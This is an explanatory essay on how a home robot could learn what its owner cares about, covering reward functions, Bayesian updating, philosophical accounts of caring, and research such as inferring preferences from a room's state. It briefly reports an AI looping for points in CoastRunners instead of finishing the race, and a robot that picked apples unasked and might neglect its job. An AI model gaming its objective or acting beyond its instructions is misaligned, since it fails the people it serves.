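# How a robot could determine what is important to the people it serves

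## Why instructions do not tell a robot what matters

Value learning is the study of how a machine can find out what the people it serves care about. A robot cannot learn this from its instructions alone, because people include very little of what they care about in the instructions they give. It has to estimate the rest from other evidence, such as what people do, how they keep their homes and how they answer questions, and then use the estimate to decide what to protect and what to leave alone.

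Suppose Ana asks her home robot to clear the storage room. (Ana and any numbers about her are made up for illustration.) At the back is an old cardboard box, taped shut, that she didn't mention. It may hold rubbish, or letters and photographs she would hate to lose.

The robot can predict that if the box goes out with the rubbish, a truck will crush it in the morning, nobody will get the contents back, and the room will have more free floor. But even a perfect simulation of these events would not show which outcome is better. To choose, the robot needs to know how much Ana values old keepsakes compared with a usable room.

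Even that knowledge would not by itself change what the robot does. *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, draws an analogy with evolution. People know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to offspring, but they use contraceptives without any sense of wrongdoing, because understanding evolution's "purpose" does not make them want to serve it. Similarly, a robot built only to maximise free floor space might describe Ana's attachment to her letters accurately and still throw them out.

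Current language models usually do what a user meant because their developers trained them to. This is MIRI's point. However clever a machine is, understanding what Ana meant is not enough to make it do what she meant, so somebody has to build it to pursue the intentions it understands.

Ana left the box out partly through forgetfulness, but there is a more regular cause. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) observes that a full specification has to cover both what to do and a much larger space of things not to do, and that people forget the second part because their surroundings already satisfy it. Ana has never had to tell anyone that the boiler should stay connected or that the neighbour's bicycle in the hall is not rubbish, so these points do not come to mind when she gives an instruction. The paper's own example is a woman who sends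 a robot to a door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Logicians identified a related difficulty decades ago, called the frame problem, which is that a description of an action has to state what stays the same as well as what changes.

Longer instructions are only a partial solution. Ana could add "don't throw away keepsakes", but the robot would still have to decide whether a cracked mug is one. She may also have forgotten that the box exists. *The Value Learning Problem* raises the possibility that people have poor access to their own goals, in which case even a list Ana wrote patiently would omit some of what she cares about. The robot cannot solve this by treating every change beyond the request as a harm, because clearing a room involves many changes and, as Shah and colleagues note, penalizing all side effects also penalizes the ones people want.

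### Scoring outcomes

To reason about any of this, a robot needs a way of writing down what a person cares about. The usual one starts from features. A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation that the robot can take into account, such as the number of dirty dishes in the kitchen or the minutes of noise at night. Each feature gets a weight, a number for how much it counts, and the weighted features add up to a score:

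R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

Here, s is a situation, the f's are its features, and the w's are the features' weights. The rule R is a reward function, which scores outcomes by how good they are for the person.

Suppose Ana has six dirty dishes in her kitchen at eleven at night, and her dishwasher makes noise for forty minutes. Each dirty dish has a weight of −2 and each minute of noise −0.1. Leaving the dishes scores −12 and running the machine scores −4, so the robot should run it. Now suppose Ana's son sleeps next to the kitchen, and a minute of noise weighs −0.5. Running the machine now scores −20, so the dishes should wait until morning. The dishes and the machine are the same in both cases, but Ana's priorities have changed. The weights represent these priorities, meaning how much one thing matters to a person relative to another when they can't have both.

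The same notation shows why omissions do damage. Leaving a feature out of the reward function has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. A robot that scored only dirty dishes would accept any amount of noise to get one more plate clean, because its reward function would not include the effect on Ana's son.

A weighted sum is a simplification because it lets a fixed amount of one thing make up for a fixed amount of another, and people do not always trade that way. For instance, noise hardly bothers anyone at noon, but it does when people are asleep. A designer can handle this case by measuring "minutes of noise while somebody sleeps" instead of all noise, but only if they think of it. Shah and colleagues wrote the features of their test rooms by hand (how many vases are broken, whether the robot stands on a carpet, which door it has reached) and list this among their unrealistic assumptions.

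### Learning the weights from evidence

The robot does not know Ana's weights. It can, however, hold several guesses about them at once, give each a probability, and shift the probabilities as it learns more. Its probability for a guess before it takes some piece of evidence into account is the prior, and its probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

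P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how likely the evidence is overall, with all the hypotheses taken together.

Suppose the robot gives a prior of 0.5 to the hypothesis that Ana cares about clean floors, then sees her take off her shoes at the door. Suppose also that 90% of people who care about their floors do this, and 30% of people who don't care do it anyway, out of comfort or habit. The probability that Ana cares and takes off her shoes is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that she doesn't care and takes them off anyway is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The posterior probability that she cares is therefore 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Her action is evidence only because the two percentages differ. If both were 90%, the robot's estimate would stay at 0.5 no matter how many times it saw her take off her shoes.

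There is usually no survey to supply those percentages, so the robot needs a general rule for how people's choices depend on what they want. Under the simplest rule, that people always choose the better option, a single mistake could mislead the robot permanently. If Ana forgot her shoes once, the robot would assign probability zero to the truth about her. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no later evidence could raise it above zero.

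Most work in the field therefore assumes noisily rational choice, often called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, but not always. In symbols,

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each option's probability is its right-hand side divided by the total for all options, which makes the probabilities sum to one. The "value" of a choice is a number, the reward the person can expect from it, and doesn't refer to what people hold to be important in life. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option.

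If one option is worth 1 and the other 0, then with β = 1 the right-hand sides are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so the better option has probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%.

| β | Chance of choosing the option worth 1 | Factor by which that choice shifts the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 |

The last column combines the choice rule with Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot is unsure which of two mugs Ana prefers, and the mug she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other 0. She takes the blue one. That choice is e^β times as likely if she prefers the blue mug as if she prefers the other, so it multiplies the odds that she prefers blue by e^β. At β = 0 she picks at random and the robot learns nothing. At β = 3 a single choice nearly settles which mug she prefers. A robot that assumes too high a β will therefore draw firm conclusions from choices Ana made without paying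 attention.

The rule depends only on differences in value, so options worth 11 and 10 give the same percentages as options worth 1 and 0. As Shah and colleagues describe the model, people choose almost at random when the difference is small and nearly always choose well when it is large. In their version, the value of an action also includes the reward the person can expect later, so walking round a vase can be the better choice even though it takes longer.

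If all of Ana's weights are doubled and β is halved, the rule makes the same predictions about her choices. A robot therefore cannot tell from her choices alone whether she cares mildly and chooses carefully or cares a great deal and chooses carelessly. It has to assume either how much she cares or how carefully she chooses, or learn one of them from another source. The rule also treats errors as random, but people make consistent, predictable errors too, out of habit or forgetfulness, and a single reliability parameter does not describe those.

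### Ana's box as a problem of probability

These tools let us reduce the storage room problem to two hypotheses, K and S. Under K, the keepsakes matter more to Ana than the space they take up, and under S, the space matters more. The reward function has two features, keepsakes preserved and floor freed, and the hypotheses differ over which carries more weight in this room. The robot starts with P(K) = 0.3 and P(S) = 0.7. We can read this prior as a guess that most people who ask for a storage room to be cleared want the space. The robot has not yet looked at anything in Ana's home or considered anything she has done.

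K and S are about Ana, and the contents of the box are a separate unknown. The robot could lift the lid and find letters, but it would only know that there is something to lose, not whether Ana wants it. Some people keep every letter, while others have been meaning to get rid of theirs for years.

With K at 0.3, S is more likely, but that alone doesn't justify throwing the box out. If the robot keeps the box for another day and S is true, Ana loses a little floor space for a day. If it throws the box out and K is true, she loses the letters for good. Assistance games are models in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. Researchers use them to study how a robot should weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely permanent one, and when it should ask.

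### Home robots in late 2026

If Ana hired a humanoid robot today, a person would probably be steering it when it reached the box. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, began offering humanoid cleaners at $30 an hour at the end of July 2026. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, told ABC News in *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI could not fully control a humanoid, so a person operates the robot from a central location with AI assistance. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises a reporter's trial of the service. Tau's cofounder, Cornelia Weinzierl, said the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help, but still needed a pilot, whose movements it copied, to make beds and do laundry. On the reporter's second visit, the robot left taps dripping and knocked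 things over. A human pilot presumably knows to turn off taps without being told, so the pilot more likely had trouble controlling the robot than understanding the job.

A pilot can apply ordinary common sense to a storage room but does not know Ana. Customers seem to make up for this by deciding in advance what the robot will see. Christine Ji let Tau's robots into an apartment for MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026). Before they arrived, she put away the mail and taped paper over photographs of herself, and she kept the robots out of the bedroom and bathroom. Tau charges a low price in exchange for video, which it uses to train later models and keeps indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion.

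The best-known robot for sale is NEO. Its maker, 1X, opened orders in 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in an early trial by *The Wall Street Journal*. 1X planned its first deliveries to private customers for the end of 2026, according to Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, published in late October by the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра (2026), still described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

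Autonomy is nevertheless improving quickly. *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 survey by Rivière and Denain for the research group Epoch AI, rated laundry folding and bedroom tidying as the household tasks closest to real use, but found that robots rarely carried their skills over to new homes. On 17 September the California company Figure published a test in 30 homes its robots had never entered. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reported that the robots, which had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. A living room counted as tidy only when all 13 to 15 toys were in the basket, and a single human safety intervention meant failure, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* by the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技.

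In that test, though, Figure had decided beforehand that a good result meant putting every toy in the basket. Rivière and Denain's definition of bedroom tidying likewise allows someone to tell the robot where each category of item belongs. Specifying the result in advance is a sensible way to measure skill, but it leaves out Ana's problem. Companies have begun to connect off-the-shelf language models to their robots, partly to decide where objects belong. The problem does arise for those models, which have general knowledge about households but none about hers.

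Some companies say their robots learn about particular owners. Tau says its robots can adapt to individual spaces and preferences, but the Scripps News report behind Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* did not evaluate that claim. At a technology fair in Wuzhen in November, China Mobile showed a robot dog with a memory module. The company's technicians told 龚 (2026), in *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, that the dog turns on the air conditioning when its owner comes home, based on the weather and the owner's habits, and that it can set a rice cooker when told "the way I usually have it". Its object-finding demonstration failed in the crowd. Remembering a setting works well when the same situation recurs every evening, but Ana has never asked anyone to clear this room before, so there is no usual way to deal with the box.

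## Choosing what the robot should try to estimate

Before the robot can estimate how good an outcome is for Ana, somebody has to decide what "good for Ana" means. It could mean that the outcome matches what she said, what she intended, what she prefers, what is in her interest or what she values. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished these targets in 2020, when researchers were using the word "value" for almost any of them. On most household jobs, the same outcome is best whichever target the robot estimates, but with the box, the best outcome depends on the target.

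### What Ana says, means, prefers and needs

Ana's instruction to clear the storage room, taken literally, covers the box, the shelves and the light bulb. Programs do follow their objectives this literally when nothing corrects them. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI trained to maximise its score drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

Ana presumably intended to make the room usable again, so a robot that followed her intention would keep the shelves. But she wasn't thinking of the box, so she had no intention about it either way. An intention can also rest on a false belief. For example, she may think she gave the letters to her sister years ago.

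Economists often infer people's preferences from what they do, and call these revealed preferences. Ana hasn't opened the box in eleven years, which looks like indifference, though she kept it through two moves. The larger problem is that behaviour is informative only about choices a person has faced, and Ana has never had to choose between the letters and the floor. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances, and may learn to want little if they have never had much. If Ana has always lived in small flats, her habit of throwing things out may reflect a lack of space more than what she values.

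A better candidate is Ana's informed preference, meaning what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. Would she keep the box if she remembered it and knew what was in it? This is close to the right question, but the robot cannot observe the answer. It has to guess what a better-informed Ana would want, and only Ana can tell it whether it guessed correctly. Even a well-informed person can also want to hurt herself or somebody else.

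The robot could consider Ana's interests, such as her health, security and relationships. It might reason that she is less likely to trip in an empty room, or that letters from an unhappy marriage do her no good. It might be right, but Ana did not ask it to decide this. Most lists of what makes a life go well include autonomy, so even a robot that considered only her interests would have a reason to leave the decision to her.

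Gabriel himself proposes aligning AI with values in a moral sense, meaning beliefs about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. Moral principles can combine a person's wishes with limits on them. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to do as they like unless they harm others. A robot needs some limits of this kind so that it would, at the least, refuse to open the neighbour's post for Ana. But her attachment to her letters is not a moral belief, so "value" needs a wider definition that covers whatever a person considers important in life.

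### Caring about something without wanting it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of this wider sense in *The importance of what we care about* (1988), an essay first published in 1982. Philosophers had mostly asked what to believe and how to behave, and Frankfurt added the question of what to care about. He distinguishes caring from wanting partly by how they extend over time. Rousse (2016) explains in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt* that a desire can be momentary, while caring involves looking ahead. A person who cares about something organises activities around it and can be hurt when it is harmed. Nimtz (2000) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a concert but decides to help a friend instead. If he cares about the concert, he still wants to go, and he also wants that desire to last.

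The distinction affects how a robot should weigh people's desires. Suppose Ana has a furious row with her sister and wants to throw out everything her sister ever gave her. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that a person has to decide whether to accept or disown a desire, and that a desire she disowns has no place among her priorities. Other philosophers hold that any desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it. A robot that followed their view would count Ana's desire as a small reason to throw the gifts away. The robot can't directly observe whether she accepts the desire, but it can wait a day. Her rage will probably have passed by then, and whatever she cares about will still matter to her.

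Frankfurt also holds that anything a person cares about is important to that person. One of his examples is somebody who takes care never to step on the cracks between paving stones. The cracks are important to this person because he cares about them, and his mistake is to care about something that isn't worth it. This principle is convenient for a robot because it only has to find out whether Ana cares about a bundle of old bus tickets, not judge whether the tickets have any worth.

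*The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002) objects that caring can blind people to what is really important to them. That seems right in some cases. If Ana cared about every newspaper she had ever bought, and the stacks blocked her only way out in a fire, her caring would not settle what is really important to her. But such cases support an exception for serious danger more than a general permission for the robot to overrule her.

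A keepsake that Ana never looks at is a harder test. She has no desire concerning the box of letters today, so a robot that looked for desires would find none. She may not care about the letters in Frankfurt's sense either. Rousse quotes him as saying that caring about a thing consists in guiding oneself by reference to it, and Ana has not guided herself by these letters for eleven years.

In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt accepts that things can be important to people who don't care about them or even know of them, as long as they are related in some way to what those people do care about. A slow gas leak is important to Ana because she cares about her life and her son's. The letters may be important to her because she loved her grandmother, who wrote them.

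In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm instead ties caring to emotions, including those a person would have if things went differently. Caring about a goal means fearing for it when something threatens it, feeling hope when it looks achievable and getting angry with people who obstruct it. On this account, Ana cares about the letters if she would be distressed to lose them, even if she rarely thinks of them. Helm also argues that Frankfurt's test, whether a person wholeheartedly endorses a desire, gives wrong answers. Someone can endorse the desire to help victims of a distant famine without caring about them, and a rejected parent can wish he cared less about his child and still care.

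Helm's account gives a robot something definite to predict, namely how Ana would react, but it can also mislead. Ana might be upset to find that the robot had thrown out a box of hers without asking, even if the box held only old phone chargers. The robot would have to separate her feelings about the contents from her feelings about not being asked.

### Preferences as evidence

Most methods for learning what people want assume that a person's rankings of options can be represented by a single score, and that the machine's job is to raise that score. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this the preferentist approach and argue against it.

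One argument against estimating preferences is that they contain too little information. A preference ranks one option above another and leaves out the reason. Suppose the robot learns that Ana would rather keep a chipped blue mug than a new one. If that is because her grandmother drank from it, the robot has learned something about whether Ana would want to keep her grandmother's letters. If it is because the blue mug holds more tea, it hasn't. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a robot that stores only rankings cannot tell how Ana would choose in a situation she has not met before.

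A single score also implies that Ana can compare any two options, either preferring one or valuing them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to experiments in which people sometimes did neither. Their own example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Ana might be unable to rank her grandmother's letters against a place for her son's desk. If she valued the two equally, a slightly nicer desk would settle the choice. If it doesn't, a score that ranks or ties them misrepresents her preferences.

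A reward that adds up scores moment by moment also cannot easily represent the wish to keep a promise unless the description of each moment includes what happened before. For example, Ana may have promised her grandmother that she would look after the letters, and nothing in the present state of the room would show it.

The usual reply is that a robot can at least observe preferences, for example by seeing which mug Ana picks up, while it can't observe values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede part of this. They note that a full list of a person's comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and of little use in a new situation, so any practical method needs a compact representation, such as a reward function. They accept a single score for narrow jobs like buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost.

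Still, calling preferences "observable" overstates what the robot can see. It observes that Ana left the box alone. To conclude that she prefers it that way, it needs assumptions about what she remembered and how carefully she was choosing. Even if it could read her preferences directly, they would only be good evidence for its real target, which is what Ana cares about and how much. If the robot aimed at her revealed preferences instead, it would take her eleven years without opening the box as the answer and wouldn't consider other explanations, such as that she forgot about it.

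Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and replace preferences with standards that suit the machine's role, which for a general helper means the ideal of a good assistant. This works well for the box, because any decent assistant would leave it until Ana came home. It helps less when there are forty boxes and Ana has ten minutes to look at them, because the robot must then choose which ones to show her, and for that it needs an estimate of what matters to her in particular.

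### Weights, goals and limits

The estimate also needs a form, such as a set of weights. With weights, enough of one thing can always make up for losing another. If intact letters count for 50 and each square metre of floor for 10, the robot will give up four square metres to save the letters, but not six. This is reasonable for dishes and noise, but it may be badly wrong for letters if no amount of floor would console Ana for losing them.

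A goal is a condition that the world either meets or doesn't, such as "the floor is clear up to the back wall". Programmers have written goals as logical conditions since the early 1970s, and extended versions can also cover time, such as "keep the letters until Ana's sister has seen them". Goals suit jobs with a definite end, like Figure's test in which every toy had to be in the basket. But a goal doesn't specify how much is worth giving up to reach it, so a robot with no other guidance would clear the floor even if that meant ruining whatever stood on it.

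Limits rule out certain outcomes, whatever the robot could gain from them. One way to build a limit is a strict order, in which the robot compares options on keepsakes first and considers floor space only to break ties. This seems to fit Ana's priorities, but it works only if the robot is sure what it is holding. Nearly every envelope has some small chance of being a keepsake, and under a strict order even a one-in-a-thousand chance outweighs any amount of floor space, so the robot would almost never throw anything away.

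A threshold is more practical. The robot might throw out an item without asking only if it has at most a 2% chance of being a keepsake. The room then gets cleared, but the risks add up. If the robot throws out 50 items, each with an independent 2% chance of being a keepsake, the probability that at least one was a keepsake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. So the limit should apply to the whole job, not to each item.

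A robot will need a mixture of goals, limits and weights. "Make the room usable" is a goal. Limits should cover losses that nobody can undo or that fall on other people. Within those limits, the robot can use weights to decide the many small matters that Ana would be willing to trade against one another, such as which shelf the paint goes on.

### Four reasons for putting things where they go

Weights have the best chance of working in those small matters, where a recent experiment tested them. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people have four main reasons for putting an object somewhere: it fits the space, it is easy to reach if they use it often, it sits near things it belongs with, or other people would expect to find it there.

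Sixty-three people arranged objects online by dragging them into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. In each room, they arranged one set of objects from scratch and rearranged one existing layout. They then rated their agreement with twelve statements, three for each of four possible reasons for their placements. One statement was "I placed each item based on my everyday routine".

People put the same objects in very different places, so a robot that used one layout for everybody would annoy most of its owners. The researchers compared two arrangements by dividing the number of placements they had in common by the number of distinct placements in the two together. The average was 0.27, slightly above the 0.25 that two people would score if they agreed about four objects out of ten. Agreement was higher in kitchens (0.33) than in living rooms (0.22).

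The four reasons were related to how satisfied people were with the result. A rise of one standard deviation in the rating for fitting the space, or for keeping related things together, was associated with roughly three times the odds of higher satisfaction. The same rise for routine was associated with 1.9 times the odds. What others would expect had no clear effect of its own, perhaps because people mostly use common sense to rule places out before considering the other reasons.

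Fashae and colleagues then gave a planning program a reward function that is a weighted sum of four scores, each from 0 to 1, for an arrangement's space, routine, grouping and common sense. The weights come from the participant's questionnaire answers, scaled to add up to one. For routine, the program subtracts the square of the difference between how often people use an object and how easy its place is to reach. For a kettle with the highest possible use, 1, the penalty is 0.01 on a counter rated 0.9 for access and 0.64 in a cupboard rated 0.2. The common-sense score comes from the language model GPT-4.

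Suppose arrangement A scores 0.9 on routine and 0.5 on both grouping and common sense, while B scores 0.5 on routine and 0.9 on the other two. Both score 0.6 on space. With the weights of one participant who cared most about routine, A gets 0.69 and B gets 0.64. With the weights of another who cared most about grouping, A gets 0.61 and B gets 0.74. The planner would therefore choose A for the first participant and B for the second.

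The researchers reported how well the planner did for four participants, whom they chose to represent different patterns of weights. They used the first task in each room to estimate quantities such as how often people use each object, and compared the planner's arrangement with what the participant did in the second task.

| Participant's main reason | Room | Weights (space, routine, grouping, common sense) | Objects the planner put where the participant did |
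|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Kitchen | 0.26, 0.21, 0.30, 0.23 | 9 of 10 |
| Routine | Kitchen | 0.34, 0.40, 0.18, 0.08 | 8 of 10 |
| Space | Living room | 0.37, 0.29, 0.17, 0.17 | 6 of 10 |
| None | Living room | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 of 10 |

The average of about 68% is encouraging but doesn't show much about the weights. Both good results come from the kitchen, where people agree more anyway. The study doesn't run the same planner with somebody else's weights to see how much worse it gets, which would be the useful comparison.

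The planner put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl for both living-room participants. Fashae and colleagues attribute the odd placements in one participant's room to that person's low weights on grouping and common sense. But the other participant gave each of those a quarter of the total weight, and the planner still put the pillow in the bowl. The problem was probably in the scores themselves, which better weights cannot fix.

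Participants who explained their choices in their own words also mentioned how things looked and what other people in the home wanted. The four reasons do not cover these, or whether an object is irreplaceable, which is the main thing the robot needs to know about Ana's box.

### When the robot has no feature for what matters

Suppose there are two boxes in the storage room, the same size, equally dusty and on the same shelf. One holds letters and the other old newspapers. If size, dust and position are the robot's only features, it gives boxes a and b the same score whatever its weights are:

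R(a) − R(b) = w₁(f₁(a) − f₁(b)) + … + wₙ(fₙ(a) − fₙ(b)) = 0

Watching Ana for longer doesn't help, because what the robot sees can only change the weights. Watching longer may even do harm, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the robot's hypotheses. If they are all wrong, the robot can still become nearly certain of the least bad one.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) found a way for a robot to detect when its hypotheses don't account for what a person wants. Researchers usually fix the rationality coefficient β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it along with the feature weights. They held the overall size of the weights constant, because scaling them up would otherwise have the same effect as raising β. If a person's behaviour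 looks close to random under every hypothesis, the robot probably lacks the feature that would explain it.

Suppose Ana sorts ten pairs of boxes, each with one large and one small box. She keeps every box that has her grandmother's handwriting on it, and so throws out the large one in five pairs and the small one in the other five. The robot's only feature is floor space, and it considers both that she wants more of it and that she wants less. With β at 3, and a difference of 1 in value between the boxes, either hypothesis gives five of her choices a probability of 95% each and the other five a probability of 5% each. The probability of all ten is below one in a million. With β at 0, each choice has a probability of one half, and all ten have a probability of about one in a thousand. The robot therefore settles on a β near zero, as if Ana were choosing at random.

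To test the method, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement and for distance from the table and the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot spread its probability over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β.

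Then the researchers changed the starting position. Some paths that avoided the person now also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence from one of these that the laptop was what mattered. The same could happen to Ana. If all her keepsakes are in small boxes, the robot will learn that she likes small boxes, and the error will go unnoticed until it finds a keepsake in a large one.

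β can also be low when no feature is missing. Most participants who had to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually. The robot's formula rated it best to lower the cup to table height immediately, so sensible demonstrations looked careless. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. They also expect missing features to become harder to detect as robots get more features, because some combination of features will fit almost any single action. The robot would then need more evidence, and more varied evidence, to detect that a feature is missing.

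Noticing that it lacks a relevant feature helps a robot even before it can add that feature. In another study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. In one task they tried to keep the cup upright, but the robot had no feature for the cup's angle. With a fixed β, the robot took their pushes as information about distance from the table. When it estimated β instead, it mostly ignored the pushes, though it still did not know that people wanted the cup upright. The robot that estimated β made significantly smaller errors than the fixed-β robot on tasks where the relevant feature was missing, and did about equally well on tasks where it was present.

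To learn that, the robot would need to add a new feature, which Bobu and colleagues leave for later work. The robot could ask Ana why she kept those five boxes, and she might say that they came from her grandmother. The robot would then have a name for the feature, but it would still need a way to measure it. A camera can detect handwriting on a lid, but most keepsakes are harder to recognize. A cracked mug, for example, may be a keepsake because of who drank from it, which a camera can't see. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about a research paper's novelty, which depends on what other people have already written.

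They suggest that language models can supply part of such concepts, having learned from human text how people use the words. Given a photograph of an object and what Ana has said about her family, a model could estimate how likely the object is to be a keepsake, and the robot could use that probability as its feature. Ana could also teach the robot by sorting a few things into keepsakes and rubbish, although people sometimes teach features poorly.

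The new feature's weight is unknown at first, but the robot can estimate it from Ana's earlier choices if it kept a record of those choices and not only the weights it inferred from them. If the ten decisions that looked random now fit with a high β, the feature is promising. The robot should still test the feature on choices it has not used yet, because with only ten boxes it is easy to find some property that separates the five she kept from the five she threw out.

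## Starting from the state of the home and common knowledge

On its first day in Ana's flat, the robot has no record of her choices, but it can look around. Ana has lived there for years and has already changed most of the things that bothered her and were easy to change. The state of her home is therefore evidence about what she wants, and the robot can use it without taking up her time.

Shah and colleagues introduced this idea with the example of Alice, whose robot has a vase in its path. If Alice wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it already, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. The vase is intact, so she probably wants it that way. By the same reasoning, most changes to a room that somebody has arranged to suit herself make things worse, so doing nothing is often a sensible default for a robot.

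A robot can also infer goals from the state of a place. If it finds a basket of apples near an apple tree, somebody must have made the effort to pick them, and so probably wants apples picked.

### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It works as follows:

1. Assume a set of weights, which amounts to a guess about what Alice cares about.
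2. Simulate what she would have done with those weights before the robot arrived, assuming noisily rational choice.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the simulated histories that end with the room as the robot found it.
4. Adjust the weights to make that total larger, and repeat.

In symbols, with w for the weights, step 3 is

P(room | w) = Σ P(history | w)

where the sum covers every history that ends in the room's present state.

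In step 4, the algorithm compares the histories that could have produced the room with what Alice would be expected to do under the current weights. If those weights make her indifferent to broken vases, the simulated Alice sometimes walks through the vase. But a broken vase stays broken, so the vase is never broken in a history that ends with it intact. The algorithm reduces this mismatch by giving broken vases a negative weight.

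A version with only two hypotheses can be worked out by hand. Suppose the robot starts by considering it equally likely that Alice cares about the vase or is indifferent to it. On any given day, she has a 5% chance of breaking it if she is indifferent and a 0.1% chance if she cares. The vase has stood in her way for 60 days and is still intact.

P(intact | indifferent) = 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

P(intact | cares) = 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.942

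P(cares | intact) = 0.942 / (0.942 + 0.046) ≈ 0.95

Each day without breakage multiplies the odds that she cares by only 1.05, but 60 such days multiply them by about 20.

Shah and colleagues compared a robot using RLSP, in small simulated rooms, with two robots that avoid side effects without considering what Alice wants. One penalised any change to the room's features, and the other penalised making situations impossible to reach again. All three went round the vase. But in a room with a moving toy train, the robot that penalised change broke the train at once, because a broken train no longer moves.

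In another room, the train ran on batteries. One of the two batteries was gone and the train was running, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted to keep the train running. Its robot delivered the remaining battery, although the instruction mentioned only a door. The other two robots treated using up a battery as damage and let the train stop. RLSP also wrongly inferred that Alice disliked having batteries, because the room would have looked nearly the same if she had wanted to get rid of them. This did no harm there, but in a home it could lead a robot to throw away spare batteries.

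The researchers designed these rooms to demonstrate particular properties of the method, so the results do not show how often it would succeed in real homes. They were also unsure whether a robot should act on the goals it infers. Without any instruction, the RLSP robot picked apples, and a robot that does this might neglect the job Alice gave it.

### When the state of a room is weak evidence

RLSP did break the vase in one room, where the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken but directly on the robot's route. If an indifferent Alice had only a 0.1% chance of breaking the vase each day, and a careful Alice 0.01%, the same calculation would barely change the odds that she is careful.

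| Position of the vase | Intact after 60 days if she is indifferent | Intact after 60 days if she cares | Probability that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| On her path | 4.6% | 94.2% | 95% |
| Off her path | 94.2% | 99.4% | 51% |

Shah and colleagues present this as a limitation of their method, which cannot identify side effects that Alice would never have caused herself. Oddly, the robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, partly because some of the possible starting points would have taken her past the vase. She had never taken those routes, but the robot considered them, so it treated the unbroken vase as evidence that she wanted it intact and walked round it.

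Ana's box is also off her path. She rarely goes into the storage room, so the years the box has spent there are weak evidence that she wants it. But suppose the box has labels from two removal firms. Each time she moved, Ana had to decide what to take. If people who would rather have the space throw out such a box in 40% of moves, and people who value the keepsakes more do so in 10%, the probability that the keepsakes matter more to her rises from 0.3 to

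0.3 × 0.9² / (0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.6²) ≈ 0.49

This assumes that Ana did the packing. If the removal firms packed everything they found, the labels are not evidence either way. RLSP always relies on the same kind of knowledge, because a robot that doesn't know how a home changes cannot tell what somebody did deliberately from what simply happened. For example, *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) points out that a vase gets dusty whatever its owner wants, so dust on it is no sign that she likes dust. The researchers gave RLSP complete knowledge of how its rooms worked, which a robot could not learn from one look at a home.

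The robot would also need to know how long things have been there. If Alice bought the vase ten days ago, the probability that she cares about it is 62%, not 95%. In the test rooms, RLSP still learned what to leave alone when it assumed too long a period, but Alice did care about the vases in those rooms, so overconfidence about them did no harm. Assuming too long a period did cause trouble with the apples, because somebody who has picked two apples in a very long time does not appear to want many.

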